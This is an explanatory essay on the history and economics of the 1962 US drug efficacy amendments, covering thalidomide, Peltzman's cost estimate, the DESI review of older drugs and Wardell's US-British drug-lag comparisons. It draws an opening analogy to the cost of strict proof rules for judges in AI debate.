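# Drug lag and the cost of strict proof rules, in drug approval and in AI debate

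## What did the 1962 drug law require, and how can a proof rule go wrong?

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show that the drug is safe and that it works, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, must approve it. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 added the requirement to show that the drug works. A rule like this stops some bad drugs and some good ones, and economists and doctors have argued ever since about how many of each. People who design AI debates face the same tradeoff. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides who is right. Nobody can check some of the arguments, including obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain an error that neither debater can locate. If the judge gives no credit to arguments that nobody can check, some true claims will fail along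 with the false ones. How large is that loss likely to be, and how much can we learn about it from sixty years of drug approval?

### Before 1962

The requirement to prove safety predates the 1962 law. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, a drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to file a New Drug Application with full reports of their safety tests. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing, allowing the company to sell the drug, unless the FDA refused the application or extended the wait to as long as 180 days.

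The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, a chapter of the agency's own history, calls this pre-market approval, which slightly overstates it. The company did bear the burden of proof for safety, meaning the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The Act required the government to refuse a drug if the tests did not show it to be safe, or if there was too little information to tell. But if no official acted in time, the drug went on sale.

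The Act did not address efficacy, but officials could hardly avoid considering it to some extent. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 study of the dispute over the drug laws, the political scientist David Seidman quotes George Larrick, the FDA's commissioner, telling Congress in 1964 that a dictionary definition of safety would have deprived patients of nitroglycerin and insulin. The agency therefore weighed the benefits of lifesaving drugs too, but it could not require a company to submit evidence of benefit. It also did not supervise the tests that came before an application. The Act exempted drugs that qualified investigators were studying, and in practice nobody monitored what those investigators did with them.

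### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Europeans were already using it widely when Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the FDA in 1960, reviewed the application. She wanted trials but found testimonials, so she used her power under the 1938 Act to delay the application. Every sixty days, for more than a year, she asked the company for more information. When a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked the drug to nerve damage, she also began asking for evidence that it would not harm a fetus. In November 1961 doctors in Europe connected thalidomide with birth defects, and the following March Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application.

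Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market, but the company had distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors under the exemption for investigational drugs. According to Seidman, about 20,000 patients received them, 624 of them reportedly pregnant, and women who had taken tablets from American sources in the first three months of pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities. The FDA has since put the number at 17. The doctors had no legal duty to tell their patients that the drug was experimental.

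It seems odd that thalidomide led to a law about efficacy, since the main complaint against the drug was never that it failed to sedate. *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation* (2002), a history of American and British drug law, notes that Kelsey had doubts about that as well. Part of the explanation is timing. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working for more than two years on legislation against the drug industry, originally targeting prices and profits, and Congress had shown little interest. Then in July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. The amendments President Kennedy signed on October 10 kept the efficacy requirement but not the price controls.

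There was also a better reason to require evidence of benefit. Any drug strong enough to be useful can do harm, so "safe" has to mean safe enough given its benefits, and an agency that cannot demand evidence of those benefits is badly placed to judge safety. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia; it was unacceptable because it caused deformities and offered only a little calm in return. The case also showed how companies generally tested drugs. They moved on to human subjects before learning what they could from animal tests, lost track of who was taking the tablets, and then sent the FDA the impressions of friendly doctors. An efficacy requirement alone would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which might well have passed as a sedative. The law's testing provisions address the case most directly.

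### What Congress added

The 1938 Act required reports on whether a drug was safe. The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) added a few words requiring the reports to also cover whether the drug is "effective in use". This requirement gets its force from a new ground for refusal. The FDA must now turn down an application that lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect its label claims, and must withdraw an earlier approval if new information shows that such evidence is missing.

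Congress also ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA didn't act on the application. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) described this as a change from automatic effect to affirmative approval. It was a large change for a company with a slow reviewer. The FDA now has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to either approve the application or offer the company a hearing.

Third, the law gave the FDA control over tests on people. The agency could require laboratory and animal results before a trial began, and could require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients personally and not to pass the drug on. Investigators had to tell their subjects that the drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged this not feasible or contrary to the subject's interests.

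Because companies already had to prove safety, the dispute over the 1962 amendments is mainly about efficacy and the stricter testing the law introduced for both safety and efficacy. Repeal would have restored the 1938 Act with its safety review, so any estimate of the amendments' harms or benefits has to use that Act as its baseline, not an unregulated market.

### Substantial evidence

"Substantial evidence" is a stricter standard than the phrase suggests. It means "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", carried out by experts with the right training and experience. Such experts must be able to conclude fairly and responsibly from these investigations that the drug does what its label claims.

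This definition specifies a kind of evidence more than an amount. Letters from a thousand satisfied doctors do not qualify, even if every doctor is right. A controlled investigation compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo, another treatment or nothing. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that without a comparison nobody can separate the drug's effect from the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect or the observer's hopes. The definition requires only that the drug do what the company claims for it, not that it work better than drugs already on sale.

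Congress wrote "investigations" in the plural but gave no number, and the FDA has generally read the requirement as two adequate and well-controlled trials. Prasad and Makary (2026) explain the statistical case for a second trial in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, which also announced that the agency would now usually accept one. If a substance does nothing, a trial has, by the usual convention, a 2.5 percent chance of favouring it by luck, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

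By the same multiplication, requiring two successful trials makes a good drug more likely to be rejected. If each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, both will succeed only 81 percent of the time, so the risk of missing the drug rises from 10 percent to 19 percent. Neither calculation accounts for a flaw that both trials share. If both compare the new drug with an outdated treatment, for instance, the second trial repeats the first one's mistake.

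A statistician who advised the FDA told Seidman that none of the tests he examined would pass if the agency held companies to the highest standards. Perfect experiments on sick people outside a laboratory hardly exist, so reviewers applying the definition had to decide how far short of the ideal a trial could fall. The text of the law gave them limited help.

Even with this leniency, the demands on companies were heavy. Seidman cites page counts from an official at the drug company Parke-Davis. The company submitted 27 pages for an epinephrine preparation in 1938, 73 for an expectorant in 1948, and 430 for another new drug in 1958. Its 1962 application for the contraceptive Norlestrin ran to 12,370 pages, and its 1968 application for the anesthetic ketamine ran to slightly more than 72,000, in 167 volumes.

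These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the amendments. They describe five different products from one company, and a contraceptive, which healthy women take for years, raises more questions than a cough medicine. Page counts were also rising before the law changed. Norlestrin's application dates from the year the amendments passed, and Kennedy didn't sign them until October, so much of the jump from 430 pages may have had other causes. The counts do show the scale of the paperwork by the late 1960s, and the studies behind those pages cost money and took time.

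### Two errors, and two ways to go without a drug

An invented heart drug, Tarvolin, can illustrate two kinds of error. A false approval occurs if the FDA approves Tarvolin when it does nothing for the heart, or when it prevents some heart attacks but causes a larger number of equally serious strokes. A false rejection occurs if Tarvolin does more good than harm but the FDA refuses it, or delays it while the company runs another trial. Neither term implies that the officials were careless, because a reviewer with little evidence can apply the law correctly and still be wrong about the drug.

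Drug lag is the time by which a drug reaches patients in one country later than in another. If British doctors can prescribe Tarvolin in 1967 and American doctors only in 1972, the American lag is five years. Whether a lag does harm depends on the drug. The United States was fortunate to lag behind Europe on thalidomide. A lag can also arise because the company applied in Britain first, in which case the FDA's reviewers may have done little to cause it.

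Drug loss occurs when a drug is never developed, or never submitted for approval, because the required proof costs too much. Suppose Tarvolin treats a rare heart condition. The company calculates that the trials would cost more than it could earn from so few patients, so it drops the compound while still in the laboratory. No official has refused Tarvolin, and the FDA has no file on it. A proof rule can therefore do harm even when the officials who administer it make no wrong decisions.

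A false approval that injures people tends to leave identifiable victims. Their families can testify, newspapers can print their photographs, and a committee can find the official who signed. After a false rejection, some patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Seidman makes a similar comparison with mining, where people will spend far more to rescue one trapped miner than they spend, per life saved, on making mines safer. He thought Congress was especially prone to this bias. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that hearings to criticise an approval had been too frequent to count, while his staff could not find one in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve. Schmidt had a motive for saying so, and at least one drug, L-dopa, seems to have won approval partly because members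 of Congress took an interest in it. But the incentive he described is real, because a reviewer who delays a good drug risks much less than one who approves a bad drug.

That does not prove that the FDA was too strict. Drug companies constantly pressed the agency for approvals, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that their pressure was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups. Some victims of false approval also go unseen, such as a person who gets worse while taking a useless pill instead of one that works. The efficacy requirement exists largely to protect such people. The harms that make the news are mostly injuries from side effects, which the 1938 Act already addressed, though weakly.

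Researchers can study a drug lag by listing the drugs that British patients had and Americans did not, and finding out what happened to the people who took them. They can't make such a list for a drug loss, because the drugs were never developed. This made it hard for the economist Sam Peltzman to defend his position when he told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the amendments had cost consumers more than they saved. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, but objected that his case did not need a list because it rested just as much on drugs that nobody had developed. Nelson told him that he had no case without a list.

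## How did Sam Peltzman estimate the cost of the 1962 law, and does the estimate hold?

Peltzman counted the new drugs that reached Americans each year, estimated how many more would have reached them without the 1962 amendments, and put a dollar value on the difference. A draft was circulating by 1972, and the economist Milton Friedman discussed it in his *Newsweek* column in January 1973. The finished paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* that September. Peltzman concluded that Americans lost far more by going without effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on everything they spent on drugs.

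Hardly anyone disputes that the number of new drugs fell, but people disagree about how much of the fall the law caused and what the missing drugs would have been worth.

### Two hundred missing drugs

A new chemical entity is a drug whose active compound nobody has marketed before. Peltzman counted these separately from other products that companies launched as new, which were combinations of known compounds or copies under another brand name. A set of tables from Stanford University reproduces his annual averages.

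| Period | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |
| 1951–62 | 42 | 298 |
| 1963–70 | 16 | 94 |

New compounds fell by about 60 percent, and the combinations and copies by slightly more. To work out how much of the fall in new compounds the law caused, Peltzman needed to know how many would have appeared under the 1938 Act. He estimated this from the size of the market. Companies spend more on research when they expect to sell more, so growing demand for medicine should bring more new drugs a little later. According to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), his measures of demand included the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. *Theory Evidence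 and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account by critics of the agency, puts the delay between demand and new drugs at two years.

Peltzman fitted his equation to data from 1948 to 1962, and it reproduced the main changes in that period. He then put in the demand figures for later years. According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), the equation predicted 41 new chemical entities a year, but the actual number was 16, a shortfall of 25 a year, or 200 drugs from 1963 through 1970.

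Peltzman's boldest step in the paper was to attribute the entire shortfall to the amendments. His equation accounts only for demand, so the shortfall also includes the effects of every other lasting change from the early 1960s. Fifteen annual observations are also rather few to support an eight-year forecast.

### What a missing drug is worth

The loss from two hundred missing drugs could be large or zero, depending on how good the drugs were. Peltzman valued them by consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay for something and what they do pay. Suppose five patients could take Tarvolin, the fictional heart drug, and a course costs $15. The second column of the table gives the most that each patient, advised by a doctor, would pay when the drug first appears.

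| Patient | Value at launch | Surplus at $15 | Value once doctors know the drug | Surplus at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $35 | $30 | $15 |
| B | $40 | $25 | $20 | $5 |
| C | $30 | $15 | $10 | –$5 |
| D | $20 | $5 | $0 | –$15 |
| E | $10 | does not buy | – | – |

At the launch values, four patients buy Tarvolin and their surplus is 35 + 25 + 15 + 5 = $80. If the drug had never reached the market, they would have lost that $80 but not the $60 they paid, which they could have spent on something else. With many buyers and a straight demand curve, the surplus is the area of a triangle, which is half the quantity sold times the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the actual price.

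The last two columns show the result if the company's exaggeration led every patient to value the drug at $20 more than it was worth. A and B still gain $20 between them, but C and D lose $20 between them, so the patients as a group gain nothing from Tarvolin. A law that kept it off the market would cost them nothing, and if the exaggeration were any greater, the law would benefit them. Peltzman therefore had to find out whether doctors' early demand for new drugs reflected what the drugs could do or what companies claimed in advertisements.

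### The test for waste

Peltzman used prices and market shares within groups of competing drugs to estimate demand shortly after a drug's launch and again four years later. If exaggerated claims had created the demand, it should have shrunk as doctors learned the truth. In the example, sales would fall from four courses to two at the same price. Seidman reports that Peltzman found little difference and concluded that doctors had wasted little on ineffective drugs before 1962, so the law had little waste to prevent. Drugs launched after 1962 gave much the same result, although the FDA was by then certifying that they worked.

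Peltzman also used expert ratings from hospitals, panels employed by state welfare agencies, and the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs. By these ratings, fewer than 10 percent of new compounds were ineffective, both before and after the law. Mulligan adds that drugs the Association rated ineffective were more common before 1963 and lost market share after launch, so doctors evidently learned something. Yet such drugs made up a slightly larger percentage of sales after the law.

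From these findings, Peltzman estimated that consumers gained about $100 million a year from spending less on ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million because fewer new drugs arrived and companies could tell doctors less about them. They lost about $50 million more because makers of older drugs faced fewer new competitors and could charge more. The net loss to consumers was therefore $250–350 million a year.

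*Trends*, a July 1973 summary of the draft in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives a wider range of $250–500 million and equates it with 5 to 10 percent of drug purchases. Those figures imply total purchases of about $5 billion a year. On this estimate, the law hurt a patient buying a $10 prescription as much as a price increase of 50 cents to a dollar would have. The comparison with a tax covers only the loss to buyers, since a tax would also have raised revenue for the government.

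Peltzman counted a loss from "less information" because early demand for a new drug was lower after 1962 than before. He blamed the law's limits on what companies could claim, reasoning that doctors who hear less about a good drug will prescribe less of it. But early demand would also fall if the law stopped companies from exaggerating, and that fall would be a benefit. Only the test for waste, which checks whether demand before 1962 was inflated, separates the two explanations. If demand was inflated, the gain from the law is larger than $100 million and the loss is smaller than $300–400 million, so an error in the test distorts both figures.

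### Disasters and delays

Peltzman left safety out of these totals because the events that matter most are too rare to average. Instead, he compared the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying an occasional great advance, such as streptomycin, which treats tuberculosis. The amendments had added at least two years to drug development. According to Reason's summary of the draft, preventing a typical disaster through two more years of testing was worth about $100 million, while delaying a drug like streptomycin cost about $1 billion. He thought the delay was at least as likely as the disaster. On these figures, the benefits of the extra testing would match its costs only if it prevented ten disasters for every such advance it delayed.

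Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, cites different figures, taken from Peltzman's 1974 book. There the estimated cost of delays to especially good drugs is $200 million, and the estimated benefit of avoided injuries is less than $50 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is now about four instead of ten, which suggests how uncertain the estimates are. They depend on the dollar value assigned to death and disability and on a guess at how often a drug as important as streptomycin appears. Peltzman did not rely on them heavily. He thought it safest to conclude that the amendments had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance, though he believed the rules were too cautious.

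An FDA official testifying about the study in 1973 rejected the whole exercise, saying he did not know "what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs". Seidman points out that the agency could have avoided using dollar values by comparing the physical harm caused by drugs with the physical harm caused by the lack of them. The FDA saw no reason to do this either, because it denied that regulation had kept any valuable drug off the market. It still told the senators that the system's benefits far outweighed its risks, without measuring either.

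### How much of the shortfall did the law cause?

The FDA also argued, correctly, that the decline in new drugs began before the law. New compounds reached a record of more than 50 a year at the end of the 1950s, according to Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), and the slowdown started some months before the amendments took effect. Peltzman's four-year averages hide this, because a peak near the start of 1959–62 can offset low numbers near the end.

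Peltzman had noticed the earlier decline. He claimed that the relationship between demand and new drugs changed with the amendments, and the FDA's witnesses did not discuss that relationship. His answer refutes the charge that he mistook an old trend for an effect of the law, but it does not rule out other causes that arose at about the same time, most obviously thalidomide. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the senators that after such a catastrophe patients, doctors and companies would all have become warier of new drugs. The number of drugs under investigation would have fallen, he said, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years".

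The decline in new drugs might have had other causes. Toxicology was becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted the new tests without any law, if only to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The rapid discoveries of the 1950s might also have used up the easier opportunities. Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, favoured this last explanation and pointed out that new drugs had become scarcer in England, France and Germany too.

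The economist Martin Baily had tried to separate the effect of the law from that of the exhaustion of research opportunities. As Grabowski and colleagues describe it, he modeled the number of new compounds per research dollar using two variables. One switched from 0 to 1 when the law changed. The other was a seven-year average of past drug introductions, a rough measure of how many good ideas companies had already used. In data from 1954 to 1969, both had an effect. Holding past introductions constant, the change in 1962 multiplied the cost of developing a drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues extended the data to 1974, the effect of past introductions was no longer statistically detectable. This weakens Schmidt's explanation, or at least Baily's way of measuring it. But Baily's variable for the law has the same defect as Peltzman's shortfall, since it also captures the reaction to thalidomide.

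Twenty-five drugs a year is therefore more likely to overstate the law's effect than to understate it. But even if the law caused only half of the $350–450 million in losses, and the benefit was still $100 million, consumers lost $75–125 million a year on balance. They broke even only if the law caused between 22 and 29 percent of the losses. A share that low seems unlikely. Peltzman found that new compounds in the United States fell 54 percent relative to those in Britain, and Grabowski and colleagues, who later compared the two countries, also attributed a large effect to the law. Gieringer cites work by Steven Wiggins, who used only data from the 1970s and estimated that regulation cut new drug introductions by 60 percent.

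### Were the missing drugs important ones?

Peltzman's calculation changes if the missing drugs were mostly trivial. *Winter's Discontent* (Green and Moore, 1973), in the *Yale Law Journal*, made this argument on behalf of Ralph Nader's consumer movement. Green and Moore wrote that any slight alteration to a molecule produces a new chemical entity, so Peltzman's count measured companies' success in winning patents and differentiating their products, and had little to do with medical progress. They cited Henry Simmons, who directed the FDA's Bureau of Drugs and counted an average of 6.86 important advances a year in 1950–63 and 5.7 a year in 1964–71.

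Simmons's figures show a 17 percent fall in the yearly rate of important new drugs, from about 96 in fourteen years to about 46 in eight. With so few drugs, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, but it could also hide a real fall of nearly half. Peltzman replied that the criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same FDA list showed a statistically significant change. Grabowski and colleagues found that medical experts do not generally agree on any list of important drugs. Most academic lists show a significant decline, as does at least one earlier FDA ranking.

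Sales figures also suggest that the law did not mainly remove trivial drugs. If it had, the remaining drugs should have won larger market shares on average. The 233 new compounds of 1957–61 accounted for 20 percent of prescription drug sales in 1961, and the 76 of 1967–71 accounted for 5.5 percent in 1971, so the average share per drug fell slightly. The decline looks smaller in dollars. Grabowski and Vernon found that new compounds' total sales in their first three years fell by 40 percent between the two periods, from $1,220 million to $727 million, while the number of compounds fell by 67 percent. But the whole market had grown in the meantime, so market share is the better measure.

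If Simmons was right and only important drugs have any value, the law would have deprived consumers of 17 percent of the valuable drugs, compared with the roughly 60 percent Peltzman attributed to it. Scaling his estimate of the losses down in proportion gives roughly $100–125 million a year, about equal to the law's benefit. This result uses the FDA's own count and the assumption most favourable to the law. That assumption is extreme, because a minor variant of an existing drug can still suit patients who tolerate the original badly.

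Green and Moore warned that dropping the requirement to prove safety would bring more disasters like thalidomide. This argument was weaker, because the repeal Peltzman wanted would have kept that requirement.

### Market demand and expert judgment

Senator Nelson held hearings between February 5 and March 14, 1973, recorded in the Subcommittee on Monopoly's *Development and marketing of prescription drugs* (1973). His staff meant to refute the critics of the amendments. They told Seidman that Chicago economics was a closed deductive system at odds with the scientific method, and that Peltzman's findings were worthless and dangerous. Nelson opened by inviting the critics to document their charges or withdraw them. The FDA testified first, and Peltzman appeared on the last day.

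Besides demanding the name of a missing drug, Nelson kept returning to the use of sales as evidence. He asked whether Peltzman thought that market demand determined a drug's scientific value. Peltzman said no, but argued that a drug that was a significant advance should sell more than the average drug. Nelson answered with the example of a drug that doctors prescribed often, though most experts thought they should hardly have used it at all.

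Both men could be right, since good drugs may generally sell well while some bad drugs sell well too. But Peltzman's method requires more than he claimed at the hearing. He inferred the value of drugs from the demand for them, so he needed high demand to be a sign of merit, and an overprescribed drug is a counterexample. There is some evidence that merit and demand go together on average. The *Canberra Hypothesis* (1975), published by Britain's Office of Health Economics (OHE), describes a study of the new compounds that companies introduced in Britain between 1957 and 1970, which found a statistically significant correlation between a drug's therapeutic merit and its sales. Such a correlation still leaves room for many expensive exceptions, which were the target of the amendments.

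The more serious difficulty is that Peltzman's test works only if doctors find out within about four years that a drug is useless. As Seidman describes the market, a doctor bears none of the loss from a bad choice, depends heavily on the manufacturer for information, and will not learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. If a patient recovers anyway, a useless pill seems to have worked, and the doctor prescribes it again. Peltzman would therefore have found steady demand even if the drugs did not work, as long as nobody noticed. Troesken (2010), in *The Elasticity of Demand with Respect to Product Failures*, notes that the market for quack medicines flourished for more than 150 years. The public bought most of those for themselves, and trained doctors presumably do somewhat better. The best evidence that doctors learn is that the drugs the American Medical Association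 rated ineffective did lose market share.

*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a 2016 reply to Peltzman, gives another reason to doubt that the 1950s are a good guide to later decades. When nobody enforces the quality of trials, a company that runs a cheap, poor trial can undercut one that runs a good trial. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same, and the average new drug gets worse over time. If that is right, the drugs of the 1960s would have been worse than those of the 1950s had the old law stayed in force, and doctors would have wasted more on them than Peltzman's test found. But this is an argument about incentives, and the record before 1962 is the only American evidence on how the old rules worked.

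Some defenders of the amendments wanted fewer drugs solely because they distrusted doctors. One congressional aide told Seidman that approving a drug meant putting another "killer drug in the hands of doctors who will misuse it". Seidman found this a peculiar defence of the law, because the FDA decides which drugs may be sold but has little power over how doctors use them. An FDA official told him that economic analysis of the subject was "kind of ridiculous".

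Peltzman seems to have enjoyed the hearing. "I had a lot of fun, given the odds," he said in an admiring profile in Reason's *Spotlight*. The White House was more receptive than the Senate. The 1975 *Economic Report of the President* cited his paper and concluded that existing laws were imposing significant costs on the economy.

McGuire, Nelson (the economist Richard Nelson) and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's paper under the same title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the same journal, where Peltzman replied. Gieringer lists the comment among the critiques of Peltzman's economic method, as distinct from his medical assumptions. Any estimate of consumer surplus has at least one technical problem, because companies rarely charge the very high prices that would show how much the keenest buyers would pay, and the economist has to assume the shape of that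 part of the demand curve. In the Tarvolin example, if patient A would have paid $80 for a course instead of $50, the surplus would be $30 higher, but sales at $15 would be the same.

James Jondrow reached the opposite conclusion to Peltzman's in a 1972 dissertation, finding that consumers gained more from the efficacy requirement than the additional tests cost. But he did not count what consumers lost by waiting for new drugs, which was most of what the critics were complaining about.

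### The FDA's review of the older drugs

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA had approved thousands of products since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and it now had to find out whether they worked. It did this through a program called Drug Efficacy Study Implementation, or DESI. The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first evaluation, then issued its own rulings. By 1984 the program had covered 3,443 products. The FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending.

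Thirty-one percent of the products failed, whereas Peltzman's experts had rated fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective and his sales data showed hardly any waste. These findings measure different things, although they look incompatible.

Peltzman's estimate concerns new chemical entities, but DESI covered products of every kind. From 1951 to 1962, companies launched about seven combinations or copies for each new compound. Many of the longest-running DESI cases involve combinations, such as a sedative with a drug against stomach spasms. DESI also covered some 400 nonprescription products, about which doctors' judgment provides little information. Companies could well have sold a great many useless mixtures even if most of their new compounds were useful.

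DESI also counted products without regard to their sales. Suppose seventy of a hundred products work and sell $10 million each, while the other thirty do nothing and sell $1 million each. Thirty percent of the products are useless, but they account for only $30 million of the $730 million that patients spend, or about 4 percent. Peltzman measured spending, so he would have reported very little waste.

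The standards of proof also differed. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes products that failed the review as "lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness". The agency asked manufacturers for data, and a company with an old product that earned little had no good reason to pay for a controlled trial. Some of the 1,051 products that failed may therefore have worked, and removing them would be a false rejection. There are errors in the other direction too. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reports that the reviewed products had more than 16,000 claimed uses, or nearly five each. The FDA put a product in the effective group if even one use passed, so doctors may have been prescribing many of the 2,225 products in that group for purposes that failed.

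These differences could account for the whole gap between 31 percent and Peltzman's figures. But the later history of DESI casts doubt on his assumption that useless drugs soon lose their buyers. The FDA lets companies keep selling a product until its case is closed, and some cases have lasted for decades. In February 2016 a federal directory still listed almost 250 product codes with active ingredients from the open cases, and about 50 of those codes belonged to products that the FDA had approved. The agency did not issue its final decision on a group of tablets combining estrogens and androgens until May 2026, in a case that dates from 1976. Doctors kept prescribing some drugs for forty years or more after the FDA first questioned the evidence for them, so either those drugs worked or doctors did not learn from experience that they failed.

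DESI also saved consumers money that Peltzman's $100 million figure appears to leave out, because he based the figure on new drugs and DESI removed old ones. To offset the losses he estimated, the law would have had to prevent $350–450 million of waste a year, or 7 to 9 percent of the $5 billion that Americans were spending on drugs. The amount needed would be smaller if part of the loss he attributed to missing information actually reflected the end of exaggerated claims. The 1,051 rejected products might have accounted for that much spending or far less, but the DESI totals don't include sales, so they can't be used to tell which.

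## Did the United States get new drugs later than Britain, and was the law the cause?

Peltzman could estimate how many drugs were missing, but not which ones, because he compared the United States with a prediction from his equation. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain, drug by drug. The two countries trained their doctors to similar standards, and both had companies that discovered important drugs. But until 1971 Britain did not require formal proof that a new drug worked.

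Wardell's lists show fairly clearly that Americans got new drugs later than the British. It is harder to tell how much of the delay came from the 1962 law, how much from the officials who applied it, and how much from other causes.

### Wardell's lists

Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) gave the first results, and Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) describes the method in more detail. Wardell listed the new compounds introduced in either country from 1962 through 1971 in nine areas of medicine. He left out vaccines, new salts of existing drugs, and anything available in either country before 1959. He took launch dates from trade indexes and checked them with fifty manufacturers. He then separated the drugs that both countries had by the end of 1971, for which he could compare dates, from those that only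 one had.

| Type of drug | Britain first | US first | Same year | Britain only | US only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Diuretics | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Respiratory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Antibacterial and similar | 16 | 10 | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| Anticancer and similar | 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Central nervous system | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Anesthetics | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
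| Analgesics and similar | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stomach and bowel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 25 | 14 | 77 | 21 |

Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The gap was much smaller for the 82 drugs that both countries had. Britain was first with 43 of them, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States was first with 25, by an average of 2.4 years. Americans' net average wait across all 82 drugs was only about nine months longer.

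That average understates the lag because it leaves out the drugs that Americans were still waiting for. If Tarvolin, the invented heart drug, reached British patients in 1967 and American patients in 1972, the table would list it as a drug only Britain had, and the average would not include its five-year delay. Metaproterenol, an asthma drug that Britain had in 1962 and the United States in 1973, was a similar case.

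The table also counts every drug equally, so Wardell tried to find out whether the missing drugs mattered. He asked specialists at British teaching hospitals what would happen if they lost some of the newer ones. The asthma specialists thought that losing two newer inhaled drugs would affect two-thirds of their patients on them. He also gave doctors in Rochester a list of twelve foreign drugs, and the average doctor had heard of 1.6 of them. Those who knew a drug usually wanted it. All nineteen who knew the properties of practolol, a heart drug, wished they could prescribe it.

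These are opinions, and they need some caution because practolol later turned out to seriously damage the skin and eyes of a few patients. Its manufacturer stopped promoting it.

### Later comparisons

In *The drug lag revisited* (1978), Wardell extended the comparison to 1972–76. In that period 82 new drugs appeared in at least one of the two countries, and only 29 percent reached both. Among the drugs that reached both, 2.4 times as many came to Britain first as came to the United States first. Britain also had 2.6 times as many drugs that were unavailable in the other country. The largest gaps had narrowed, but the United States was still behind in drugs for heart disease, peptic ulcers, depression, epilepsy and migraine.

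The next update, *The drug lag* (1989), covers 1977–87. Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. Among drugs that both countries had, Britain led by an average of 60.7 months when it was first, and the United States led by an average of 28.9 months when it was first. The British lead was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years. It was 3.2 years for heart drugs and for drugs acting on the central nervous system, 2.9 for cancer drugs, 2.0 for anesthetics and analgesics and for gastrointestinal drugs, 1.4 for endocrine drugs, and 0.8 for drugs against infections. The overall lag stayed at 1.9 years from 1978–82 to 1983–87.

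By 1987 the gap in exclusive drugs had almost closed, with 70 available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, a ratio of 1.3 to one. Over the same years, Britain's average lead on drugs available in both countries had grown from 2.8 years to about five. These changes may be connected, because a drug that only Britain had counts as a shared drug with a long British lead once it reaches the United States. Americans seem to have been getting more of the drugs that the British had, but years after them.

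### Heart drugs

By the end of 1971 Britain had every heart drug that the United States had, and ten more. Even this understates the gap, because the FDA approves drugs for particular uses. Propranolol, the first widely used beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure), came to Britain in 1965 and to the United States in 1968, which Wardell counted as a three-year lag. But the FDA at first approved it only for irregular heartbeats and a few rarer conditions. It did not approve propranolol for angina, the chest pain of heart disease, until 1973, and by 1975 it had still not approved it for high blood pressure. American doctors could legally prescribe the drug for these uses without approval, but the company could not give them instructions for doing so, and doctors would be in a weaker position if a patient sued.

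Several FDA staff members told Seidman that a single official had been able to block heart drugs. They said the official distrusted everything companies told him and believed there were already enough drugs on the market. "Both are sound attitudes, but he carried them to extremes," one staff member said. By this account, the FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

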